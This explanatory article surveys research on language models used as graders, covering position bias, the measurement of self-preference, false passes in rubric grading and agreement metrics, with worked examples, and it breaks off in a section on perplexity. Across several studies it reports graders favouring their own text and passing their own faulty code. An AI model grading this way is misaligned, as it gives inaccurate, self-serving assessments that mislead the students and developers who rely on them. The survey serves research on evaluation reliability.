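# Self-preference, keyword reward and version drift when language models grade text

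## How a language model grades text

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. With the right instructions, it can also mark an essay or choose the better of two answers. A grader is a model prompted to score texts, rank them, or pass or fail them. Research papers mostly call it an "LLM judge" or call the method "LLM-as-a-judge". The generator is the person or model that wrote the text.

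The practice spread quickly after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human raters in over 80% of comparisons, about as often as the human raters agreed with each other. As of 2026, researchers use graders to mark examination answers, as in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), and to rate academic papers, as in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026). Companies run them in hundreds of documented production systems, according to *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026).

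A grader can rate a text higher because the same model, or a similar one, wrote it. It can give credit for expected keywords even when the answer shows no understanding. Its marks can also change when the developer replaces the model, even if the essay and instructions stay the same.

### What goes in and what comes out

A grader works only from its prompt, which contains instructions, usually a rubric (a list of what a good answer should do), and the text or texts to assess. Some prompts also include a reference answer, which can greatly reduce errors. On ten mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. The failures fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when the researchers had it solve the problem separately and then pasted that solution into the prompt.

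In pairwise comparison, the prompt contains two texts, and the grader picks the better one or declares a tie. This format brings out small differences, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of texts, so 10 essays make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. A forced choice can also suggest a difference where there is almost none. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of good answers and also score each answer alone. The average gap between the scores was only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale for one model and 0.36 for the other, yet both models still picked winners in the pairwise comparisons.

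In direct scoring, the grader gives each text a number on a scale. With many texts, this takes fewer gradings than comparing every pair, and a school can set a pass mark on the scale. But the prompt rarely defines what a 7 means. Scores tend to bunch on one or two values, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to fluctuate more than pairwise verdicts if the grading model changed.

Rubric grading splits the judgement into criteria and asks of each one whether the text meets it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe software that sends every criterion to the grader in a separate call, which makes it less likely that a good impression on one point will colour the next. The grader returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", with a reason of one or two sentences. In its simplest form, which *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) sets out, the total is a weighted sum:

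score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ

Each v is 1 if the text meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, and the weights w add up to 1. An answer that meets criteria worth 0.5 and 0.2 but misses one worth 0.3 scores 0.7. Rao and Callison-Burch tested their software on answers to university chemistry questions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash matched the human marker on 78.0% of 819 verdicts, and on 80.7% when the prompt included five marked examples.

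### From probabilities to a score

The printed verdict hides some information. Before each token, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the letter "A" looks the same on the page whether its probability was 51% or 99%. Where the software exposes these numbers, researchers can turn them into a preference score. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, use this formula:

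score for A = P("A") / (P("A") + P("B"))

The division removes any probability that went to a tie or to stray tokens. If a grader gives "A" a probability of 0.60, "B" 0.20 and everything else 0.20 (invented figures), the score for A is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) applies the same formula to "yes" and "no", which suits a single rubric criterion. It notes that the method is limited in practice because the commercial service it examined returns only the 20 most probable tokens.

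Direct scores can be refined in a similar way, by averaging the possible marks weighted by their probabilities. If a grader puts a probability of 0.6 on a mark of 7 and 0.4 on a mark of 8, the most probable mark is 7 but the weighted average is 7.4. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on two collections of human preferences, using four models and several prompt formats. The average agreed better with the humans in 92 of 120 cases, partly because it produced fewer ties.

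These probabilities are less informative when the prompt asks for an explanation before the verdict, because the explanation usually settles the verdict. Wang and colleagues found that a written explanation cut the spread of GPT-4o's direct scores on one collection from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) concludes that the verdict token then only repeats a decision already made in the explanation, so its probability cannot show how close the alternatives were. Wataoka and colleagues took their probabilities after an explanation, which probably makes their graders' verdicts look more certain than they would have been without one.

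### Why the grader receives both orders

Some graders show position bias, meaning they favour whichever text comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of content. Zheng and colleagues tested for this by presenting pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases. Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, did so in only 23.8% and favoured the first answer in 75.0%.

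Newer models differ widely in how much the order of the texts affects their verdicts. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first text's win rate was from 50% for 21 graders, and found a gap of 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B. Even for a single model, the direction of the bias can vary with the material, so a bias measured on one kind of text is a poor guide to the bias on another. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first text in Yagubyan's 29 tasks. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the same model's verdict depended on the order in 329 cases, and in 273 of those it chose the second text both times.

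The usual remedy is to grade each pair twice, with the order swapped. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same text won both times, and a tie otherwise. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also counted a win in one order and a tie in the other as a win.

With probabilities, one averages the text's scores from the two orders. The text that scored 0.75 in first position is second after the swap. If the grader now gives "A" a probability of 0.50 and "B" 0.30, the text scores 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375, and its average over both orders is 0.56. The grader picked the first text each time, so counting verdicts would give a tie, while averaging slightly favors this text.

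Averaging does not fully correct for a grader's preference for one position. If that preference is strong, differences in the texts' quality barely change the grader's probabilities, and the averaged scores cluster around 0.5. The grader then appears worse at telling good texts from bad than it is. *OSCAR* (2026) estimated that, after averaging, the measured sensitivity to quality of Meta's Llama 4 Scout was 54% of the value from a statistical model that accounts for position separately.

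Rubric grading involves no second text, so the order of texts can't affect the score, which Pombal and colleagues count as one of its advantages. Order within the prompt can still matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines position bias caused by the order in which a prompt lists the possible scores or the criteria.

### Random error and systematic error

The same grader can give different verdicts on the same pair of answers, because most systems choose tokens partly by chance. Yagubyan repeated each comparison 50 times and found that, on average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority. About 11 repeats were enough for a majority vote to match the 50-trial result 95% of the time. These figures probably overstate the role of chance in ordinary grading. Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality and randomized their order between trials, so position bias must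 account for some of the differing verdicts.

Chance variation of this kind is random error, and averaging several calls reduces it. The error falls with the square root of the number of calls, so if single marks typically stray by 6 points, the average of nine calls strays by about 2. Averaging doesn't reduce systematic error, which pushes marks in the same direction every time. If a grader's systematic error makes its marks 20 points too low, their average will still be 20 points too low, however many calls are made.

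Consistency is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. A grader that always chose the first text would be perfectly consistent. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to this pattern, with very high agreement between repeated runs and a strong position bias. In essay marking, Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 graders and found that nine needed only one call for a reproducible score. Yet on three of four sets of English essays, even the best grader's marks differed more from human marks than two trained human raters' marks did from each other.

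Some systematic errors affect a whole batch of texts. Severity is how far a grader's scores lie, on average, below or above a reference for the same texts. Sunkavalli's graders differed in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Other systematic errors affect only texts with a certain property. In educational testing, the construct is the quality that a score should measure. A construct-irrelevant feature is a property of a text that affects its score but isn't part of the construct, such as elegant phrasing in a physics exam.

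### What correlation and kappa leave out

Researchers usually check a grader by comparing its marks with human marks. Correlation measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together, with 1 for perfect step and 0 for no linear relation. It takes no account of the level of the marks, as five invented essays make plain:

| Essay | Human mark | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
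| 2 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| 3 | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| 5 | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 50 |

Grader B marks every essay 20 points lower than Grader A. Both have a correlation of 0.90 with the human marks, because subtracting the same number from every mark does not change their order or spacing. But with a pass mark of 60, the human marker and Grader A each pass four essays, while Grader B passes two. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a test of reasoning in German law, reports the average size of the errors as well as the correlation.

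Kappa is a different kind of measure, which corrects agreement for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when some marks are more common than others. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021) points out that giving every essay the most frequent mark can produce an accuracy of 60% or more, but a kappa of zero. Raw agreement is also much higher than kappa for current graders. In Norman and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of human verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, but its kappa was 0.51. Part of that gap probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out.

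When marks are on a scale, large errors should count more than small ones. Quadratic weighted kappa, the standard measure in automated essay scoring, weights each disagreement by the square of its distance, so an error of three steps counts nine times as much as an error of one. *DSBench* (2024), a collection of data-science tasks, describes how to calculate it from two tables. The first records how often each human mark occurs with each predicted mark, and the second gives the frequencies expected if the two sets of marks were unrelated. The measure equals 1 minus the ratio of the first table's weighted total (the observed disagreement) to the second's (the disagreement expected by chance).

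For Grader A in the table, the squared differences from the human marks average 40, against 400 if the same marks were paired at random, so weighted kappa is 1 − 40/400 = 0.90. For Grader B the averages are 440 and 800, which gives 0.45. The conventional bands used in *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) class the first as "almost perfect" agreement and the second as "moderate". Severity lowers weighted kappa, but a low kappa does not show that a grader is severe, because a grader with the right average and a muddled order could also score 0.45. The average signed difference, which is 0 for Grader A and −20 for Grader B, distinguishes severity from muddled order.

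### One answer, four grades

Suppose a student must answer an exam question on why bread dough rises, and the rubric gives marks for explaining the roles of fermentation, carbon dioxide and gluten. The student writes two plain sentences. The scores below are invented, and each is the average of many calls, so it contains almost no random error.

| What changes | Text | Score out of 100 (invented) |
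|---|---|---:|
| Nothing | The yeast eats sugar in the flour and gives off gas. The gas gets stuck in the stretchy dough and puffs it up. | 60 |
| Wording | Dough rises because yeast consumes the sugars in flour and releases gas, which becomes trapped in the elastic dough and causes it to expand. | 70 |
| Rubric terms | The student's two sentences, followed by: "Fermentation, carbon dioxide, gluten." | 75 |
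| Version of the grader | The student's two sentences, unchanged. | 45 |

The reworded answer makes the same claims as the original in the smoother prose typical of language models. Such prose is model-styled writing, whoever wrote it. If the grader's own model reworded the answer, the extra 10 points may reflect self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others. If another model by the same developer reworded it, the points may reflect family preference.

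The added terms earn 15 points, although the student has not said what fermentation is or what gluten does. A grader that rewards them treats vocabulary as evidence of understanding. The last score comes from the next version of the grader, which gives the same answer 15 points less. This is a version shift, and with a pass mark of 50, the student now fails.

It takes a judgement from outside the grader to tell whether the 10 points for wording are an error. A teacher might also find the second text clearer and give it 65 instead of 60, and then only half the gain would be an error. Researchers therefore need a reference label, a verdict they take as correct. It can come from human raters, a panel of other models or, for computer code, running the program.

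## Measuring whether a grader favours its own text

The simplest measure of self-preference is the gap between the scores a grader gives its own texts and the scores it gives everyone else's. This gap mixes bias with quality, because the grader may have written the best texts. Suppose a strong model picks its own answer over a weaker model's in 80 of 100 pairs (invented figures). The same count would be correct if its answers really were better in 80 pairs, and 15 too high if they were better in only 65.

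Differences in quality can also hide self-preference. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) had four small models grade texts against a checklist of yes-or-no questions about regulatory compliance. All four scored their own texts level with or slightly below the average for other model families, with gaps of −0.001 to −0.045. The paper suggests that the checklist suppressed self-preference. But the comparison doesn't correct for quality, so the small models may have favoured their own texts and still scored them no higher because those texts were less compliant.

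Researchers have tried to separate self-preference from differences in text quality by comparing the grader with some other standard, and their estimates depend heavily on the standard they chose.

### Human votes as the reference

Wataoka and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and choose the better answer. For each of eight models, they took the pairs that included the model's own answer, had the model grade them, and calculated:

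self-preference = P(grader picks its own text, if humans preferred it) − P(grader picks the other text, if humans preferred that one)

Each term is a recall, the share of cases of one kind that the grader gets right. The score is 0 when the grader is equally reliable in both kinds of case.

Humans preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 as a grader agreed in 1,852 of them, a recall of 0.945. In another 278 pairs humans preferred the other model's answer, and GPT-4 agreed in only 118, a recall of 0.425. The difference between the two recalls is 0.520, the highest score of the eight models. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, two small open models, had the next highest scores. The others were closer to zero, and three had negative scores, which suggests they underrated their own answers.

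Using human votes corrects for average quality, since GPT-4 isn't penalised for choosing an answer that people also chose, but it doesn't correct for mistakes in the votes. Suppose a model's answers are better in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and people vote wrongly in one pair out of ten. People would then prefer the model's text in 820 pairs, 810 of them correctly, and the other text in 180 pairs, 90 of them correctly. A grader that always chose the better answer would agree with people in 810 of the 820 pairs (0.988) and 90 of the 180 (0.500). Its bias score would be the difference, 0.488, which is almost as high as GPT-4's even though the grader has no bias.

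An error rate of one in ten is realistic, because two raters who each make independent mistakes at that rate would agree in 82% of cases, about as often as the human raters did in Zheng and colleagues' study. For a weak model whose answers are better in only 100 of the 1,000 pairs, the same calculation gives a score of −0.488. Noisy votes alone could therefore produce a high score for the strongest model and negative scores for weak ones, which is roughly what Wataoka and colleagues found. GPT-4 may well have favoured its own text, but 0.520 is not a reliable estimate of how much.

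### Votes for a wrong answer

Questions with checkable answers avoid the noise of human votes. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used three collections: MATH500 (mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge) and MBPP+ (short programming tasks, which the researchers checked by running the code). Eleven graders compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents. The researchers then kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, and calculated what they call the harmful self-preference propensity:

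propensity = pairs where the grader picked its own wrong answer / pairs where its own answer was wrong and the other was right

Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model in the test, had a propensity of 86% on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Yet when it picked its own answer on MATH500, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. Both figures can hold because propensity covers only the pairs where the grader's own answer is wrong, while the 97% covers all the pairs where it picked its own answer. Suppose, using invented figures, that a grader's own answer is right in 450 pairs and wrong in 20. If it picks its own answer in 440 of the 450 and 17 of the 20, its propensity is 85% (17 of 20), but 96% of its votes for itself are correct (440 of 457).

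Models that answered more questions correctly were also more accurate graders, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three collections. These models gave fewer wrong answers, but they were more likely to pick their own answer when it was wrong, most clearly on MATH500 and MMLU.

This measure counts only pairs in which the grader's own text was worse, so the grader can't have chosen its text because it was better. But every pair then concerns a question the grader got wrong, where its judgement is weakest. A model that calculates 12 when the answer is 14 will probably accept 12 from any source. An 86% propensity could therefore reflect a preference for its own text, a failure to recognise the right answer, or both.

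### A panel of other models as the reference

Most of what graders assess has no checkable answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, took the majority verdict of three models as the reference: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They kept these models separate from the ones they tested in the main experiments. Their DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, is:

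DBG = win rate the grader gives its own texts − win rate the panel gives the same texts

Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, for example, answered 500 requests from AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions. Qwen gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, while the panel gave it 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score was −2.2 points. Llama gave Qwen 50.0%, so comparing only the two models' figures would suggest that Qwen slightly favours itself.

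The panel can also be wrong. On 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, it gave the larger model a 66% win rate, and human annotators gave it 63%. But the panel agreed with the humans on only 74 of the pairs. The win rates were close because most of the disagreements cancelled out, which might not happen with other models or kinds of text.

DBG scores are also hard to compare between graders, because the same bias has less effect when one text is clearly better. In the model behind the score, the probability that a grader picks its own text is σ(quality gap + bias), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A bias of 0.5 raises a win rate of 50% to 62%, but a win rate of 90% only to 94%. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, won 92.4% of its comparisons when the panel judged them and 93.0% when it judged them itself, which gives a DBG score of 0.6. A second reasoning model, built on the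 same base, won 49.0% with the panel and had a DBG score of 4.8. QwQ had much less room to inflate its result, so its lower score does not establish that it is the fairer grader.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split this kind of score into two opposing errors:

score = (1 − a) × h − a × (1 − m)

Here a is the share of pairs in which the grader's own text is better, h is how often it picks its own text when that text is worse, and m is how often it picks its own text when that text is better. Suppose the grader's text is better in 60 of 100 pairs. It wrongly rejects its own text in 15 of those 60 and wrongly prefers it in 15 of the other 40. The score is 0.4 × 0.375 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0, although the grader picked its own text in more than a third of the pairs where that text was worse.

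A grader can also get a high DBG score by judging poorly. One that picks winners at random gives itself a win rate of 50% however bad its answers are, so if the panel awards it 8%, its DBG score is 42 without any self-preference. Chen, Wang and colleagues paired Qwen models of different sizes with Llama-3.1-70B and found a DBG score of 41.7 points for the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), but only 2.1 for the one with 14 billion. They concluded that larger models have less self-preference, but random grading could also explain the smallest model's high score.

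Two other measures compare a grader with other graders. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank outside graders give the same answer. Every grader ranked its own answer more favourably than the outsiders did, including models whose answers rarely came first, and the effect remained after corrections for answer order and generous scoring. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of graders, measures how far a grader's preference for a related model's text exceeds what human labels justify, then subtracts the same excess for six control graders. The subtraction removes any preference for a style that graders in general like more than humans do. The result was still positive for most of the pairs tested, each of which matched a grader with its own model or a related one. Neither method removes the errors that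 a particular grader makes because of gaps in its knowledge.

### Comparing one mistake with another

Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for those gaps. They begin with a question on which the grader's answer lost to a reference answer, either because it was objectively wrong or because a panel preferred the other. They then find a different model whose answer to the same question also lost to the same reference. The grader compares each losing answer with the reference, in both orders, and the researchers subtract one probability from the other:

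excess = average of [P(grader picks its own losing answer) − P(grader picks another model's losing answer)]

Suppose a grader gives a probability of 0.45 to its own wrong solution of an equation and 0.40 to another model's wrong solution (invented figures). Only the 0.05 difference counts as self-preference, because a grader that can't solve the equation would have given any wrong solution 0.40. When several other models failed the same question, the researchers averaged the probabilities for those models' answers.

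They applied this to four earlier experiments, including those of both Chen groups, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. These rows from their results show how differently the control can turn out:

| Grader | Task | Picks own losing answer | Excess over other models' losing answers (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 30.0% | −6.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | QuALITY | 35.3% | 6.5 |
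| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 |

Qwen2.5-7B picked its own wrong answers about reading passages 30.0% of the time and other models' wrong answers 36.5% of the time, so if anything it favoured its own answers less. Gemma-2-9B picked its own inferior answers in 43.5% of cases and other models' in 20.6%. Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves about half of its votes for itself.

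The control also reverses the trend with size. Against Llama-3.1-70B on AlpacaEval, the Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters picked its own losing answers 49.8% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, and picked other models' losing answers about as often. The excess for a model's own answers was still slightly negative at 3 billion parameters, then rose to 3.3 percentage points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. The small models' large DBG scores therefore came mostly from poor grading, while the larger models made fewer errors but a greater share of those errors favoured their own answers.

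A second analysis measured how certain the graders were, using entropy, which here is 0 when a grader gives one answer all the probability and 1 when it splits the probability evenly. A grader's average entropy on its own losing answers correlated at 0.85 with its average entropy on other models' losing answers. A conference summary of the paper gives the example of a grader assessing translations into a language it barely covers. Its verdicts are close to random whoever wrote the translations, so some will favour its own by chance.

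The paper's abstract and introduction describe its two headline figures differently. According to the abstract, 51% of the examples in earlier findings remain statistically significant, and these examples cover 89.6% of total self-preference. According to the introduction, the grader's uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference, leaving about a tenth that it does not account for.

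The results cover 54 combinations of grader and task, and they agree with the introduction. The average relative drop after the control is 89.6%, excluding four combinations on news summaries. The other figure, 52%, is the share of combinations, rather than single examples, that remain significant (28 of 54).

Even the introduction's version is easy to overread, because combinations with a negative excess count as drops of more than 100% and pull the average up. Capping these drops at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. In absolute terms, the graders in those 50 combinations picked their own losing answers 39% of the time on average, with an excess of about 5 points. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites the figure of roughly 90% to support its view that most reported self-preference may come from flawed measurement. This reasoning fits studies that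 count votes for a grader's own losing answers, but it does not extend to a DBG score or a medical ranking, which start from a different quantity.

The control may sometimes remove too much, because two answers can both lose to the reference while one is much better than the other. On two collections of news articles, GPT-4's excess was −17.8 and −22.8 points. The comparison summaries came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer than GPT-4, so their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's, and the numbers could reflect that instead of a marked bias against its own summaries. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that this is a particular problem for subjective tasks. They also found that a grader's overall win rate correlated at 0.85 with the average win rate of the models matched to it, so large mismatches in ability are probably not typical.

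### False passes in rubric grading

In rubric grading, the corresponding error is a false pass, where the grader marks a criterion as met although the text fails it. Pombal and colleagues measured self-preference as a ratio:

ratio = false-pass rate for the grader's own texts / average false-pass rate for texts by unrelated models

The false-pass rate is the share of unmet criteria that the grader marks as met. Self-preference is measured by dividing the grader's rate on its own text by its rate on text from other models. A generally lenient grader has a high rate on both, so leniency cancels out. The second rate excludes other models from the grader's family, since a preference for their text would mask a preference for its own.

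One study tested 12 graders on IFEval, whose 541 prompts contain rules that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. Eleven of the 12 self-preference ratios were above 1, meaning the grader favoured its own texts, but only those for Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen 3 235B (1.30) were clearly above 1. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.48 to 2.53, which includes both a strong preference for its own texts and a strong bias against them.

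On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, each hidden test of a program became a criterion, and the grader had to say whether the program would pass. GPT-5's ratio was 20.15, with an interval from 16.57 to 24.58. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of 5.97, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 1.78 and Qwen 3 235B had 0.83. Yet GPT-5 was also the most accurate of the 12 graders, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Invented counts show how both can be true:

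| Author of the programs | Failed tests | Wrongly passed | False-pass rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The grader itself | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Unrelated models | 20,000 | 200 | 1% |

The ratio is 20. But with 12 models and 5,685 tests each, the grader gives 68,220 verdicts, and the 240 false passes are 0.35% of them. The 40 that favour the grader raise its pass rate by 0.7 percentage points. A large ratio is therefore a poor guide to how far a model's final score will move, especially when the grader makes few errors on other models' work.

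Pombal and colleagues checked whether GPT-5's failures are just harder to spot. They grouped the graded programs by how accurately all 12 graders had judged them and recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio was 13.74 and 14.66 in the two hardest groups, 7.36 in the next, and 0 in the easiest. Difficulty explains some of the original ratio of 20.15, but not most of it.

These bands do not settle the concern that Roytburg and colleagues raised. GPT-5's own programs fail only on problems it could not solve, while a weaker model's programs often fail on problems GPT-5 can solve, where it can easily see the mistake. Both kinds of failure can end up in the same band because the bands reflect the average accuracy of 12 graders, not which problems GPT-5 can solve. A test that separates self-preference from inability to solve the problem would have GPT-5 grade other models' failed programs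 for the same problems it failed.

The interval around 20.15 is probably also too narrow, because Pombal and colleagues resampled individual test verdicts. The 5,685 tests belong to only 177 problems, and one misunderstanding can make a program fail many tests at once.

Their third collection, HealthBench, has about 48,600 criteria for medical conversations, many of them matters of opinion such as tone. The reference was the majority verdict of five graders from different developers. To measure how much self-preference changed a model's total score, the researchers took the deviation of each grader's score for itself from the reference score and subtracted that grader's average deviation across all models. Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale, and GPT-5 by 4.6. Llama 4 Maverick underrated itself by 0.2 points.

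The design may explain part of that result for Maverick. It was one of the five graders behind the reference, so its verdicts helped define what counted as correct, and Pombal and colleagues note that such a panel leads to underestimates of self-preference. GPT-5 wasn't on the panel, though GPT-oss-120B was. Self-preference wasn't the only source of large deviations. The largest in the comparison was Gemma 3 4B's score for GPT-5, which was 12.5 points too low.

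On IFEval, self-preference was significantly more severe in pairwise comparison than in rubric grading or direct scoring. This result covers only the open models, because including GPT-5 and the Claude models would have cost too much.

### Pairs of equal quality

The measures of Chen, Wei and colleagues and of Roytburg and colleagues cover only texts that deserved to lose. In practice, graders often choose between two adequate answers, where even a slight preference can decide the result. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs to measure self-preference. Twenty models answered 100 questions each, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both advised soaking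 a dirty showerhead in a bag of vinegar, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

Self-preference is measured as how often a grader chooses its own text over an equally good one, minus a baseline from pairs of equally good texts that don't include its own. The baseline is meant to remove other habits, such as a preference for one position or for a general style. To qualify, a grader must first pick the better text in at least 80 of 100 pairs with a quality gap of 2.5 points or more. This excludes models that seem neutral only because they guess.

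Yang and colleagues found that more capable models often showed no less self-preference than weaker ones, and sometimes showed more. The controlled results for the Qwen models go in the same direction, although the study design was very different.

The method's weak point is how it decides that two answers are equal in quality. GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points, more than twice the gap that the researchers treat as negligible. When three human experts grouped answers by quality, their groups matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs. That is fair agreement, given that the researchers deliberately chose close cases, but some of the pairs classified as equal must contain a better answer. If a strong model wrote the better answer and then chose it, that choice was not bias.

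### What remains under the strictest controls

Of all these methods, the matched comparison by Roytburg and colleagues best separates self-preference from ignorance, and the effect remains. By chance alone, about three of their 54 tests would be significant at the 5% threshold, but 28 were. The effect was significant in all six tests on translation and truthfulness, five of eight on AlpacaEval, and seven of 11 each on MMLU and programming. It was much rarer elsewhere, appearing in two of 11 tests on mathematics, one of three on reading comprehension and none of four on news summaries.

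The number of significant results depends partly on how many losing answers were available. Llama-3.1-8B's excess of 1.0 point in programming passes the threshold, while Qwen2.5-7B's excess of 9.4 points in mathematics, based on only 29 wrong answers, just misses it. Qwen2.5-72B is the clearest case among the checkable tasks, with excesses of 20.0 points in mathematics, 19.3 on MMLU and 10.3 in programming. Its rate of voting for its own wrong programs was among the lowest of the 11 graders before the control, but its excess was the largest afterwards.

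These sizes are still rough because they depend on how answers are matched. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with two stricter rules, one using only answers that contained the same error and the other using only the two models closest to the grader in accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B's average excess over the three checkable tasks fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points under either rule. Qwen2.5-32B's excess stayed at about 12 points under the first rule but fell to 3.9 under the second, with a standard error just as large. The general finding holds under the original rule and both stricter ones, but the figure for an individual grader can change by a factor of three.

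The newest grader in those tests was Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the evidence comes from Pombal and colleagues' ratios, which don't control for questions the grader itself got wrong. GPT-5's ratio of 20 in programming is therefore strong evidence that GPT-5 passes its own faulty programs unusually often, but weaker evidence that it does so because it wrote them.

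The effect on a final ranking depends on how often the grader's own text is the worse one. An excess of 19.3 points adds about 2 points to a model's win rate if its answer is worse in a tenth of the pairs, and nearly 10 points if it is worse in half. A gain of either size could change the order of two closely matched models, but would not lift a poor model above a much better one.

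## Why graders favour their own text

Some self-preference remains under the strictest controls, and researchers have proposed several causes. The grader may recognise its own text and score it differently. It may favour familiar wording, whoever wrote it. Its scores may change when the prompt states who wrote the text. It may also accept the content, mistakes included, because the same model reached the same conclusion when it wrote the answer.

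These causes would lead to different grading errors. If graders reward familiar wording, an essay by a student who happens to write like the grading model gains as much as the model's own text. If they reward text they recognise as their own, the student's essay gains only when the grader mistakes it for its own.

### Recognition

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) links self-preference to self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own texts from those of other authors. In the paper, the term refers only to this measurable ability and doesn't imply that a model has any notion of itself.

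GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, which also contained human summaries. Each model saw pairs of summaries and chose the better one in one prompt and the one it had written in another. The researchers turned both choices into probabilities and averaged them over the two orders in which the summaries could appear. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, while Llama 2 could tell its summaries apart only from human ones.

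The researchers then fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples of a particular task, to change how well they recognised their own text. After this training on summaries of 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own text over 90% of the time. Their self-preference rose roughly linearly with their recognition scores, even when the training and the test used different news collections.

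Because fine-tuning of any kind might have changed the models' preferences, the researchers trained other copies as controls. Some were trained to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and others to always answer "1" or to answer at random. All these copies fell on the same line. The researchers also checked whether training had made the models write better summaries, but graders slightly preferred the original models' summaries.

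Some of these controls are weaker than they look. A model that always answers "1" averages 0.5 over both orders on either question, so it would land near the middle of the line whatever causes self-preference. Strong position bias has a similar effect. Before training, GPT-3.5 reversed its preference in 58% of pairs when the order changed, and Llama 2 in 89%. If training on pairs made the models less sensitive to order, any slight preference for their own text would show up more clearly on both questions, and the two scores would rise together without one causing the other.

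The results for individual pairs are also mixed. After training, the rank correlation between GPT-3.5's confidence that it had written a summary and its preference for that summary rose from 0.41 to 0.74 on one collection. For Llama 2, the same correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.58. Panickssery and colleagues describe their results as evidence for a causal link but not proof.

### Familiar wording

A grader may also favour its own text without recognising it, simply because the wording is familiar. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of N tokens, it is:

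perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

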